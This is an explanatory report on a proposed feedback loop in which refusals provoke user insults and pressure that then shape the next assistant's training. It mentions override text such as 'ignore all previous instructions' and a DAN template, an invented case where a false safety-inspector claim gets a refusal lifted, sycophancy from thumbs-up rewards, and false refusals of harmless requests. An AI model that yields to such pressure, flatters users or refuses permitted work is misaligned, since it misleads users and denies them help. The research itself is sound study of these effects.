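# Do refusals make users hostile, and does that hostility shape the next model? Feedback loops in training AI assistants on user conversations

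## What is the proposed feedback loop?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text. Companies have trained them to answer questions and carry out requests. An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of a request, either because its developer's safety rules forbid an answer or because it lacks the ability. Companies train new assistants partly on records of how people used earlier ones. In the proposed feedback loop, if refusals provoke insults, pressure and tricks from users, those reactions end up in the records and may change how readily the next assistant refuses.

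In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that she can store them apart. The assistant replies that it cannot help with toxic gases. This is a false refusal, meaning that the developer's own rules would allow the request. She calls the assistant a useless idiot, and it apologises and declines again. She then falsely claims to be a certified safety inspector and says it must drop its restrictions for official business. This time the assistant lists the dangerous pairs, starting with bleach and ammonia. She writes "Finally, perfect" and presses the thumbs-up button.

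The best lesson a later model could learn from that record is that her first question deserved an answer straight away. But it could also learn that claiming official authority gets answers, that an assistant should give in when someone insults it, or that people who ask about toxic gas go on to lie and become abusive, and so deserve more suspicion. Nothing in the text marks the first lesson as the right one. Which of these a model learns depends on which parts of the record the company keeps and where in training it uses them.

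### How companies train an assistant

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. It can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave such a model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. A model that had gone through the later stages answered in two sentences.

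The first of those later stages is imitation. The company shows the model example conversations with good replies and adjusts it to make those replies more likely. Lambert explains that developers normally leave the user's words out of this calculation, so the model receives them as context but isn't trained to produce them. An assistant that imitates logged conversations therefore learns how to reply to insults, not how to write them. Developers can also choose whether to train on every assistant reply in a conversation or only the last. In the cupboard conversation, training only on the last reply, the list of dangerous pairs, teaches the model to give in to a false claim of authority. Training on every reply also teaches it the two refusals.

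Training by imitation requires someone to supply a good reply, and comparing replies is often easier. People look at two or more replies to the same request and say which is better. The records of their choices are called preference data. The preferred reply doesn't have to be good, or even correct, as long as people judge it better than the alternatives.

The company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a judge would prefer one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% for a reply that scores one point higher, and about 88% for one that scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the judges' actual choices as closely as possible.

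The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much during this stage, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation against it produces replies that score well for bad reasons. Companies now repeat and mix these stages over many rounds, and they add rewards for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same basic process for ChatGPT, in which the model first learns to imitate ideal replies and then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

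### Where conversation logs can enter

A conversation log is the stored record of what users wrote and what the assistant answered. It can feed almost every stage after the first, and the routes differ in how much of the user's reaction they carry along:

- A company can pick good replies from the logs as examples to imitate, or have a stronger model rewrite the poor ones.
- It can take only the users' requests and have the new model answer them afresh during reinforcement learning.
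- It can show live users two replies and record which they prefer. Lambert notes that some applications use such choices for training and others only to compare models.
- It can train a reward model on user signals, which are traces of a reaction in a live product, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a continued chat. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with a million examples from live chats, labelled by whether the user had put a heart on the reply.
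- It can learn from the user's next message directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares how likely each word of the reply is with and without the complaint in view, and that difference tells the training algorithm which words to make rarer.

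OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both list user conversations as possible training material under certain conditions.

When a model learns from thumbs-ups and complaints, what it learns depends on what users were reacting to. The concern is contamination, the part of the training data that reflects users' reactions to the earlier model's policy instead of the quality of its replies. The woman's thumbs-up is partly contamination because she was rewarding both a decent list and the end of an argument that a better assistant would not have started.

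### Anger, pressure and harmful requests

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) separates three kinds of behaviour that are often lumped together as abuse of AI. It draws on 777,453 English conversations, most of them from a public site where visitors try out and compare chatbots. Affective hostility means insults, threats or abuse aimed at the assistant. Coercive pressure means trying to force compliance, with or without anger, through commands, false authority or prepared override text (typically opening with "ignore all previous instructions"). The third kind, a request for harmful content, may be polite and need not be aimed at the assistant.

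The woman at the cupboard first showed affective hostility, then applied coercive pressure. She never asked for anything harmful, but the assistant treated her as if she had.

The distinction has consequences for the loop, since the behaviours turn up at different moments. Zeng and colleagues found coercive pressure most often in a user's opening message, while insults and threats grew more common as conversations went on. Override text in an opening message cannot be a reaction to a refusal in the same conversation. (It could still be a habit that the user picked up from refusals in earlier ones, which a log of separate conversations will not reveal.)

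Tone is also a poor guide to purpose. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, wrote requests that read the same whatever the user's purpose. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes may be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. Even a polite second attempt at such a request can be adversarial. An angry complaint can also be legitimate. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who wanted help comparing two coloring-book pages. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't view images, and the student's only response was "dumbass".

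Another student in the same logs asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job as a community assistant, hoping for an interview answer in the first person. ChatGPT replied that a language model has no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and received an outline, followed by a sample response. This was technically a workaround after a refusal, but there was nothing devious about it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, includes rewording and restarting among users' ordinary responses to inaccessible links, broken forms and unclear output. A filter that treated every reworded request as an attack would therefore also flag harmless ones like this student's.

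### The four links

For the loop to exist, four things have to happen in turn:

1. A refusal policy, meaning the pattern of what an assistant declines and how, changes the way users behave.
2. The changed behaviour alters the logs.
3. The altered logs enter training.
4. Training changes the refusal policy of the next assistant.

Evidence exists for individual links in the loop. No known study has followed the effects of a change in refusals through users' reactions and a training run to the next model's refusals, so the complete loop is a hypothesis.

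The clearest causal evidence on whether refusals change users concerns their feelings. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 replies that ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. The kind of reply affected participants' reactions far more than the innocent or malicious purpose they had been assigned, and a vague partial answer cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But participants rated ready-made replies to ready-made requests and never wrote back, so the study could not test whether frustration leads to hostile messages. Zeng and colleagues found more hostile messages after refusals in real conversations, but this is only an association. Users who make illicit requests may be more likely both to be refused and to become hostile.

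Repetition may matter more than any single refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that refusals repeated word for word lead to a dead end in which the user escalates or stops. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users can see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and notes that little research has considered frequency. Since one odd refusal is unlikely to sour many users, it makes sense to consider refusal policies rather than individual refusals.

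*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sampled replies from two public collections of conversations and found that less than 3% were refusals. Refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, and most complaints were about bad answers. If that holds for commercial products, the training data would contain few hostile reactions to refusals on average. The loop could still matter for the narrow set of topics where refusals cluster.

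Logs store only what users type, so they are an incomplete record of how users react to a model. The student who typed "dumbass" left after two turns, and a user who leaves in silence adds no complaint. A strict assistant may also drive away its mild users and keep the persistent ones. Hostility in the logs therefore has two sources: selection, meaning which users a model attracts, and elicitation, meaning what its replies provoke. Only elicitation within conversations fits the story of the cupboard, but a refusal policy could affect the logs through both.

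The company decides whether logs then shape the next model. It may filter them, and it may train on much larger amounts of other data. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that synthetic data, written by AI, has taken over much of the work. By contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes a deployed model that updates continually from its own conversations. Its experiments used a fixed dataset, but the proposed design would remove the pause between one model and the next, so user reactions could feed back into the assistant that caused them.

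### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the logs do get through. The next model could become more permissive, more restrictive or more appeasing.

The permissive outcome follows most directly from user signals. People rarely react with a heart to a refusal, and Han and colleagues observed that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Liu and colleagues similarly found in chat logs that users tended to praise replies that complied with improper requests. A permissive shift would counteract strict refusals, since a strict model annoys users, its successor refuses less, and fewer users are then annoyed. But the correction may not stop at false refusals, because a reward model that gives refusals low scores will also penalize valid ones.

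A developer might instead read insults and false credentials as signs of attack, and train the next model to be warier of users who resort to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra shows that this is practical, since OpenAI trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. This is not evidence that anger triggers the flag. But if angry users with harmless requests were treated more strictly, they would be refused more often and have more reason to be angry.

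Research on performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later face, has general terms for these two directions. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a loop self-fulfilling when, for example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. They call a loop self-negating when, for example, a hospital predicts that a patient will return and provides follow-up care that prevents it.

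The appeasing outcome doesn't fit neatly into either description. In this case, the next model apologises, flatters or agrees more, whether or not it complies with more requests. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after it had become too eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. This is evidence about user ratings in general, and hostile conversations may have played no part. It is also unclear how appeasement would affect the next round of logs, because a softer tone might calm people or might teach them that anger gets results.

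The outcomes can also be mixed. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that training rewards a model both for trusting the user and for distrusting the user, so the same angry message could push the model in either direction. The argument rests on the structure of training, and its prediction of an internal marker for hostile users has not yet been tested. Opposite changes can coexist in one product, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra unnecessarily refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. The same model's refusals can also become stricter for flagged users. An average refusal rate would not separate these two changes.

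## How much hostility do conversation logs contain, and where does it come from?

Few users attack the assistant, at least in the public logs that researchers have studied most closely. Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat it in about nine of every thousand messages. They try to push the assistant into something in most of those nine, and express anger in only one or two.

Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, containing about 1.5 million user messages to 25 models, just under two per conversation. The conversations come from the comparison site Chatbot Arena and a demonstration page for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Many visitors came to test the models, often with ready-made prompts meant to override their restrictions or with requests for explicit stories. People who use an assistant for work or homework probably behave differently,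 and the models are long out of date. The researchers warn against applying their rates to commercial products, though they expect the patterns to carry over better than the rates.

### Two detectors that rarely agree

The researchers used two detectors on every user message. One is a lexicon of search patterns in eight categories, for phrases such as "you're useless" or "ignore all previous instructions". The other is an OpenAI moderation classifier that marks harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its labels came with the dataset.

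The lexicon flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier labeled 16,484 messages as harassment or hate, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means the two detectors agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

The detectors disagree so much because they detect different things. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions contains nothing toxic, so the classifier doesn't flag it. But it does flag a request for racist jokes, which isn't an attack on the assistant. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged and judged that 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. A company that cleaned its logs with a moderation classifier alone would therefore remove many requests for toxic text and leave in most of the coercive pressure.

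### Why 4.96% shrinks to 0.90%

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages. That figure includes every message the classifier marked as sexual, violent or related to self-harm, regardless of whom it was about. If we count only messages that the lexicon flagged or the classifier labeled as harassment or hate, the figure falls to 3.00%.

Most of those flags were still false alarms. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the flagged messages and decide whether the user was speaking to the assistant in their own voice. Quotations, fiction, code and translation exercises didn't count. The model confirmed about 39.5% of the lexicon's flags, after weighting for how common each category was. It also confirmed 35.0% of the messages flagged by both detectors and 8.1% of those flagged by the classifier alone. Applying these shares to the three groups leaves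 roughly 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of the total.

Some of the lexicon's categories are much more reliable than others. The last column of the table below is the share of messages flagged, multiplied by the share of those that Claude confirmed.

| What the lexicon looks for | Share of user messages flagged | Confirmed in the sample | Estimated real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override text | 0.43% | 61 of 74 | 0.35% |
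| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 57 of 78 | 0.33% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 9 of 78 | 0.09% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 13 of 79 | 0.07% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 21 of 70 | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 36 of 73 | 0.01% |
| Identity-based hate | 0.010% | 1 of 76 | almost none |
| False authority | 0.002% | 9 of 23 | almost none |

Profanity, insults and threats together make up about 0.13% of messages, or one in 800. This is the closest available estimate of affective hostility in these logs, but it is rough. One of the researchers rechecked 55 profanity cases without seeing Claude's verdicts and accepted nine, while Claude had accepted six. Using the researcher's judgement would raise the combined estimate to about 0.17%.

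Override text is more common, but much of it is copied. The 6,403 messages flagged for it contained only 2,199 different texts, and 191 were copies of a single template for a supposedly unrestricted persona called DAN. A training set that included all the flagged messages would contain many copies of one person's trick.

These corrections deal with false alarms but not missed cases, and the detectors do miss some. The woman in the cupboard example called the assistant an idiot, which the lexicon would catch. It would probably miss her false claim to be a safety inspector, because its list of professions includes doctors, lawyers and customs officers but not inspectors. Zeng and colleagues looked at 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that share held throughout the logs, the true rate would be above 10%, many times the corrected estimate. But the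 sample was tiny and came from one part of the dataset. All four cases involved pressure for roleplay or explicit content, so they give little reason to think the detectors missed many insults.

### Do abused models provoke abuse?

Some models received far more hostility than others. Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations, the share of conversations in which the classifier found harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. This difference alone does not show that FastChat-T5 made people angry.

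Hostility in a user's first message must come from selection (the users a model attracts), because the model hasn't said anything yet. Hostility after a reply can also come from elicitation (what the model's replies provoke). Zeng and colleagues found that the rate of hostility in first messages varied 35.8-fold between models, from 0.20% to 7.03%. After a reply, it varied only 6.7-fold, from 0.34% to 2.26%.

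The figure of 35.8 is fragile because the model at the bottom of the range, a version of Llama 2, had only six flagged first messages, and because users often pasted in the same prompts. Without the duplicates, the range shrinks to 15.4-fold, still more than twice the range after a reply. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from their users. Someone who opens with a template designed to extract racist jokes adds to a model's total however the model responds. Several of the most-abused models had little safety training, which makes them an obvious choice for anyone who wants such jokes.

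Some of the hostility after a reply must also come from people who arrived with hostile intentions and took a few messages to show them. The comparison may therefore understate how much hostility users bring to the conversation.

Reading this as a result about abuse has two problems. The researchers used the classifier for the comparison because it treats every model's traffic the same way, but by their own checks, only about 13% of the messages it labelled as harassment or hate were aimed at the assistant. So the comparison is mainly about which models receive requests for toxic material, and the pattern for insults could be different. The dataset also doesn't separate chats with a model the visitor had picked from anonymous comparisons, in which visitors didn't know which model they were talking to. Some of what looks like selection may come from people tailoring their prompts to a known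 model.

Refusals may also affect which users each model attracts. If a strict model's refusals lead people to take the same requests to a laxer one, the strict model's logs will look less hostile than the laxer model's. Checking this would require following individual users from one model to another, but the dataset has no user identifiers.

### What happens after a refusal

The most detailed evidence from logs on the first link of the loop, from refusals to hostility, comes from Zeng and colleagues. They examined 721,020 pairs, each made up of an assistant reply and the user's next message, and estimated how the odds of a hostile next message changed when the reply contained a refusal. They controlled for several other factors, including whether the reply contained an apology, how long the reply was and how far the conversation had gone.

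The odds ratio for a refusal was 1.97. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 1.97 means that the odds nearly double. How much that matters depends on the starting point. For replies without an apology, the lexicon flagged 1.66% of next messages. Using that as the baseline for refusals too, which is an assumption, the conversion goes like this:

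1. A chance of 1.66% corresponds to odds of 0.0166 / 0.9834, or about 0.0169.
2. Multiplying by 1.97 gives odds of 0.0333.
3. Odds of 0.0333 correspond to a chance of 0.0333 / 1.0333, or about 3.2%.

The rate of flagged messages would then be about 1.6 percentage points higher after a refusal, or 16 more flagged messages per thousand refusals. Nearly 97% of refusals would have no flagged message right after them.

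Users who are already hostile tend to stay that way. A flagged message raised the odds of the user's next message being flagged 26.6-fold, far more than any refusal did. Once the researchers controlled for this, the odds ratio for refusals fell to 1.72, an increase of about 1.2 percentage points from the same baseline. With the moderation classifier as the measure of hostility, the odds ratio for refusals was 1.84 before this control and 1.60 after it.

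It is hard to say whether controlling for earlier hostility overcorrects or undercorrects. If an earlier refusal provoked that hostility, the control removes part of the effect that the feedback loop depends on. But the control doesn't fully account for what the user is asking for, and an illicit request can lead to both a refusal and a flagged message.

The measures of hostility and refusal are also too broad for this question. The lexicon counts override text and sexual demands as hostility along with insults, so a user who calmly pastes in a jailbreak after a refusal counts the same as one who starts swearing. The search for refusals matches phrases such as "as an AI language model, I", and only 77% of a sample of 60 matches were real refusals. It also doesn't separate false refusals from justified ones, although users might well react differently to each. The odds ratio is evidence that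 refusals and flagged messages occur together in these logs, but measuring how many of those messages refusals cause would require experiments that vary the refusal itself.

### Why apologies seem to help and hurt

Apologies show a similar pattern, and for these Zeng and colleagues report the raw rates. The lexicon flagged 3.16% of messages after an apology and 1.66% of messages after other replies, a difference of 15 per thousand. The odds ratio was 1.56 with the usual controls and 1.25 after also controlling for earlier hostility.

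Many apologies are also refusals, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". More than half of the genuine apologies in a sample came with a refusal or no real answer. But leaving out replies that contained refusals did not weaken the association between apologies and hostility. The lexicon also classifies "stop apologizing" as an aggressive demand, so it counts some complaints about apologies as hostility. This doesn't explain the association, because the odds ratio rose to 1.69 when the researchers repeated the analysis without aggressive demands and the other unreliable categories.

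Even so, apologies can account for only a small part of the hostility. The dataset has 59,300 apologies followed by another user message. If apologies caused every extra flagged message that came after them, they would account for about 890 of the nearly 13,000 messages flagged after any reply, or 7%.

The relationship reverses when whole models are compared. Across 24 models, those that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. Both results can be true at once. Suppose that model A apologises in 20% of its replies, and that its users turn hostile 2% of the time after an apology and 1% of the time otherwise. Model B apologises in 5% of its replies, and its users turn hostile 6% of the time after an apology and 3% otherwise. Within each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology. Yet the overall rate is 1.2% for model A and about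 3.2% for model B, because model B's users turn hostile more often whether or not it apologises.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that apologetic models tend to be better trained, and that better-trained models attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Their data fit the explanation about frustration better. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, those users' first messages should be less hostile, but how often a model apologised had almost no correlation with the hostility of first messages. With only 24 models, any explanation is tentative.

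Given this reversal, a developer who noticed that its apologetic models received less abuse, and trained the next one to apologise more, could be copying a side effect of good training rather than the reason for the lower abuse. Comparing logs from strict and permissive models has the same weakness. The strict models may also differ in quality and in the users they attract, so overall hostility rates don't show how a refusal affects hostility within a conversation.

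### Hostility over the course of a conversation

The lexicon flagged coercive pressure in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. It flagged profanity, insults and threats in 0.84% of first messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. These rates are not corrected for false alarms.

Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the rate still rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Zeng and colleagues looked at this fixed group to test whether the later rise came from mild users leaving early while angry ones kept going. They interpret the result as frustration building up.

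That may be right, but the measure allows another explanation. Most flags in this group are for profanity, and Claude confirmed only about one in nine of those in the sample. Many of the false alarms come from stories and roleplay, which could also become cruder as they go on. The researchers measured the lexicon's accuracy for each category but not for each stage of a conversation, so they can't rule this out. If frustration is the cause, any effect of refusals should appear in the later messages, although wrong answers build up over a long conversation too.

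### What newer data add

Searchable, an analytics company, has published a much newer count, with less detail on how it was made. The company analysed 8 million messages that people volunteered from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Огромное количество людей оскорбляет ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports the company's main finding that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted one of these assistants in the past year. Derogatory words made up 19.1 of every 10,000 words that users typed or spoke.

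The two figures, one user in three and one message in 800, are compatible because each user sends many messages. If each message had a 0.13% chance of being hostile, a person who sent 300 messages in a year would have about a 32% chance of sending at least one hostile message. Real hostility is less evenly spread, because much of it comes from the same people and the same bad sessions. The share of users who have ever sworn at a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much abuse a training set would contain.

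Like the lexicon, the count of derogatory words can include language that isn't aimed at the assistant. NEWStalk 870 describes it as the number of swear words or slurs, and users can swear about their boss or in a short story. None of the press accounts explains how Searchable recruited its volunteers or separated abuse of the assistant from other swearing. People who agree to share their conversations may also be more careful about what they type.

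The company's breakdown of causes is more relevant to the feedback loop. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, the company attributed 52% of hostile messages to ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, and misunderstandings, and 8% to safety refusals and lecturing combined. Liu and colleagues similarly found in older logs that most complaints were about bad answers.

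Refusals may be more likely than ordinary replies to precede an insult and still account for few of the insults in the logs, because refusals are uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 3% of replies. If the same were true of Searchable's conversations, the 8% share would mean that refusals and lectures came before hostile messages more than twice as often as the number of refusals alone would predict. The comparison is loose, because the logs differ and Searchable's category includes lectures that came without a refusal, but it fits the odds ratios from 2023.

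Searchable also found that 31% of complaints containing profanity were resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm ones, according to 24 Канал. The gap could equally mean that people swear more at problems the assistant can't solve or that rudeness backfires, which press coverage treats as proven. Either way, there is no sign in these figures that anger helped users get their complaints resolved.

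Surveys of users are weaker evidence about what logs contain, because they rely on memory and often ask about manners instead of abuse. In a Tidio survey described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, most people said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and many were polite and rude in the same conversation. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found that 27% of 2,000 Americans thought it was fine to be rude to AI or shout at it, but this doesn't show how many had done so.

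A low rate of politeness isn't necessarily a sign of hostility. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey in which about two thirds of the people who were impolite to AI said they were just keeping it short.

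Better data now come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A panel of US volunteers shared them with researchers. The project has so far concentrated on what people ask about and when. Because the volunteers shared a full year of conversations, researchers could use a panel like this, but not the 2023 logs, to check whether someone who meets several refusals in one week opens the next week's conversations with override text.

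## Do refusals make users hostile or evasive?

Experiments show clearly that people dislike refusals, but there is much less evidence on whether a refusal makes someone insult the assistant or change tactics, for example by rewording the request, adding context or claiming authority. A user who dislikes a refusal may simply accept it or leave.

A user's dislike of a refusal can enter a training set through votes and ratings, even if the user types nothing more. Hostility and changed tactics enter through the user's next message, which few studies have recorded.

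### Why a refusal might provoke people

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, people who lose a freedom, or see it threatened, feel reactance, an unpleasant arousal that motivates them to win it back. The feeling is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat seems more severe. Psychologists can test for reactance by giving people the same facts with either a mild or a forceful recommendation against a behaviour, then checking whether the forceful version makes them keener on it.

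The frustration-aggression hypothesis concerns blocked goals rather than lost freedoms. In 1939, John Dollard and colleagues at Yale argued that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. Two years later, Neal Miller, one of the group, weakened the claim, arguing that frustration prompts several kinds of response, of which aggression is only one.

The theories make different predictions about chatbots. If people get angry because something blocks their goal, an assistant that can't open a file should annoy them about as much as one that refuses to discuss its contents for safety reasons, provided they need the answer equally badly. Reactance theory predicts a stronger reaction to the safety refusal, because people learn from it that they aren't allowed to have the answer. It also predicts that a lecture will strengthen that reaction, and that people will look for another way to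 get what they asked for.

No known experiment has measured reactance to a chatbot's refusals. The closest is *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), which compared a chatbot that adapted its stance to the user's with one that kept its own. Average reactance was 2.09 with the adaptable chatbot and 2.75 with the consistent one. A complimentary tone made no significant difference to reactance. If refusals work similarly, friendlier wording may do little to reduce reactance in a user who still doesn't get the answer.

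### How much people dislike refusals

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each participant used four mock chatbots and rated eight replies on seven-point scales, including one for how blocked, disappointed or annoyed they felt. The replies came in five styles:

- A direct refusal declines without elaborating, as in "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal adds the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
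- Partial compliance gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the request.

Participants rated explained refusals and redirections above direct refusals but below partial compliance, and even partial compliance did worse than a full answer.

Participants' ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected from the model. Each participant played a role with an innocent or malicious motive. The motive had little effect by itself, but participants reacted worse to refusals in the malicious role than in the innocent one. If people mainly resented false refusals, we would expect the opposite. However, the participants were only acting, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character.

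Zheng and colleagues also tested how six models score the five styles. Five were reward models widely used in training, and the sixth was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The models often scored partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal, although people preferred it. When a request came with a malicious motive, several models ranked the direct refusal first. Two others ranked full compliance highest for requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive. Depending on the reward model, training could therefore produce an assistant that refuses in the style people like least, even without any influence from hostile users.

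*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* tested how the frequency of refusals affects people. In the experiment, 599 people each received 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. Some replies were correct, some were fabricated, and in four of the five groups, some were refusals that cited inability, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals. Satisfaction with the fabricated answers fell in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than the correct ones.

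Explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also didn't find a system's other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused, so they don't seem to have taken the refusals as a sign of caution. If ratings like these became preference data, they could teach a model to make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

### Votes on real requests

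Participants in both experiments judged replies to questions they hadn't chosen to ask. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own requests, then vote for the better of two replies or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right about 88% of the time on replies it hadn't seen. It separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information. It also identifies disclaimers, which raise one of these concerns but still attempt the task.

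| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

This is good evidence that refusals themselves lose votes. Both replies respond to the same request from the same person, so differences between users can't explain why refusals do so much worse than normal replies. Differences between models could explain part of it, but after controlling for the models, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the request, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

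Voters' choices also depended on the wording of the response and on the request. Disclaimers did far better than refusals, so voters seem to have tolerated a warning as long as it came with an attempt at an answer. Among ethical refusals, longer ones won more often. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when a moderation classifier had flagged the request as sensitive, and 7% when it hadn't. However, 70% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal had no such flag. Many were for things like edgy jokes or help with cheating in a video game.

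Pasch left out conversations with more than one turn, partly because users might have added context or tried to get round a refusal in them. This made the votes easier to interpret but removed the messages that would show what people did after a refusal.

### When a refusal sounds like a judgement

Voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, which fits reactance better than frustration, since both kinds leave the user without an answer. Pasch suggests that people feel the system is judging their intentions. But the two kinds of refusal followed different requests. Someone who wants to hack a computer may care more about the answer than someone who wants today's gold price, and that alone could affect the vote.

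There is some evidence that refusals sound judgemental. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots tended to begin refusals apologetically and then tell the user what was "important" or "not appropriate".

Newer models rarely apologise when they refuse. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used another model to label the replies. About 77% of the replies were refusals. Of these, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. We may therefore learn little about current assistants from the association between apologies and hostility in the 2023 logs.

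An expression of concern can sound like an accusation. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, one model declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that this response treats the request as a symptom of illness and may provoke the user to contest the refusal, but they did not test this on users. All their requests were harmful, so the results don't show how models word refusals of harmless requests.

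Tang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026) asked people who use chatbots for mental health support how refusals felt. They surveyed 32 users, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user, who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, was angry that it would put limits on their conversation. Another felt betrayed when a chatbot wouldn't help during an online argument. A third mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, a kind of recommendation he found infantilising.

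These users reported later responses that were milder than their initial feelings. Two came to see the refusal as a reasonable precaution, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Six people are too few to show how common these responses are, and someone who swears at chatbots may be less willing to volunteer for an interview about it. But the accounts do show how a log could be misleading, because a user might type something angry and accept the refusal an hour later, and the log would include only the angry message.

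The interviews also complicate the case for partial compliance. One user said that evasive replies might feel gentler to newcomers, but that regular users learned to recognise the stock phrases. She preferred a plain refusal because she could at least tell what was happening. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants saw each vague reply once and never had to rely on it, so the advantage of vague replies might shrink with repeated use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give replies of this kind, which imply some compliance but don't do what the user asked.

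### Whether a chatbot's manner affects hostility

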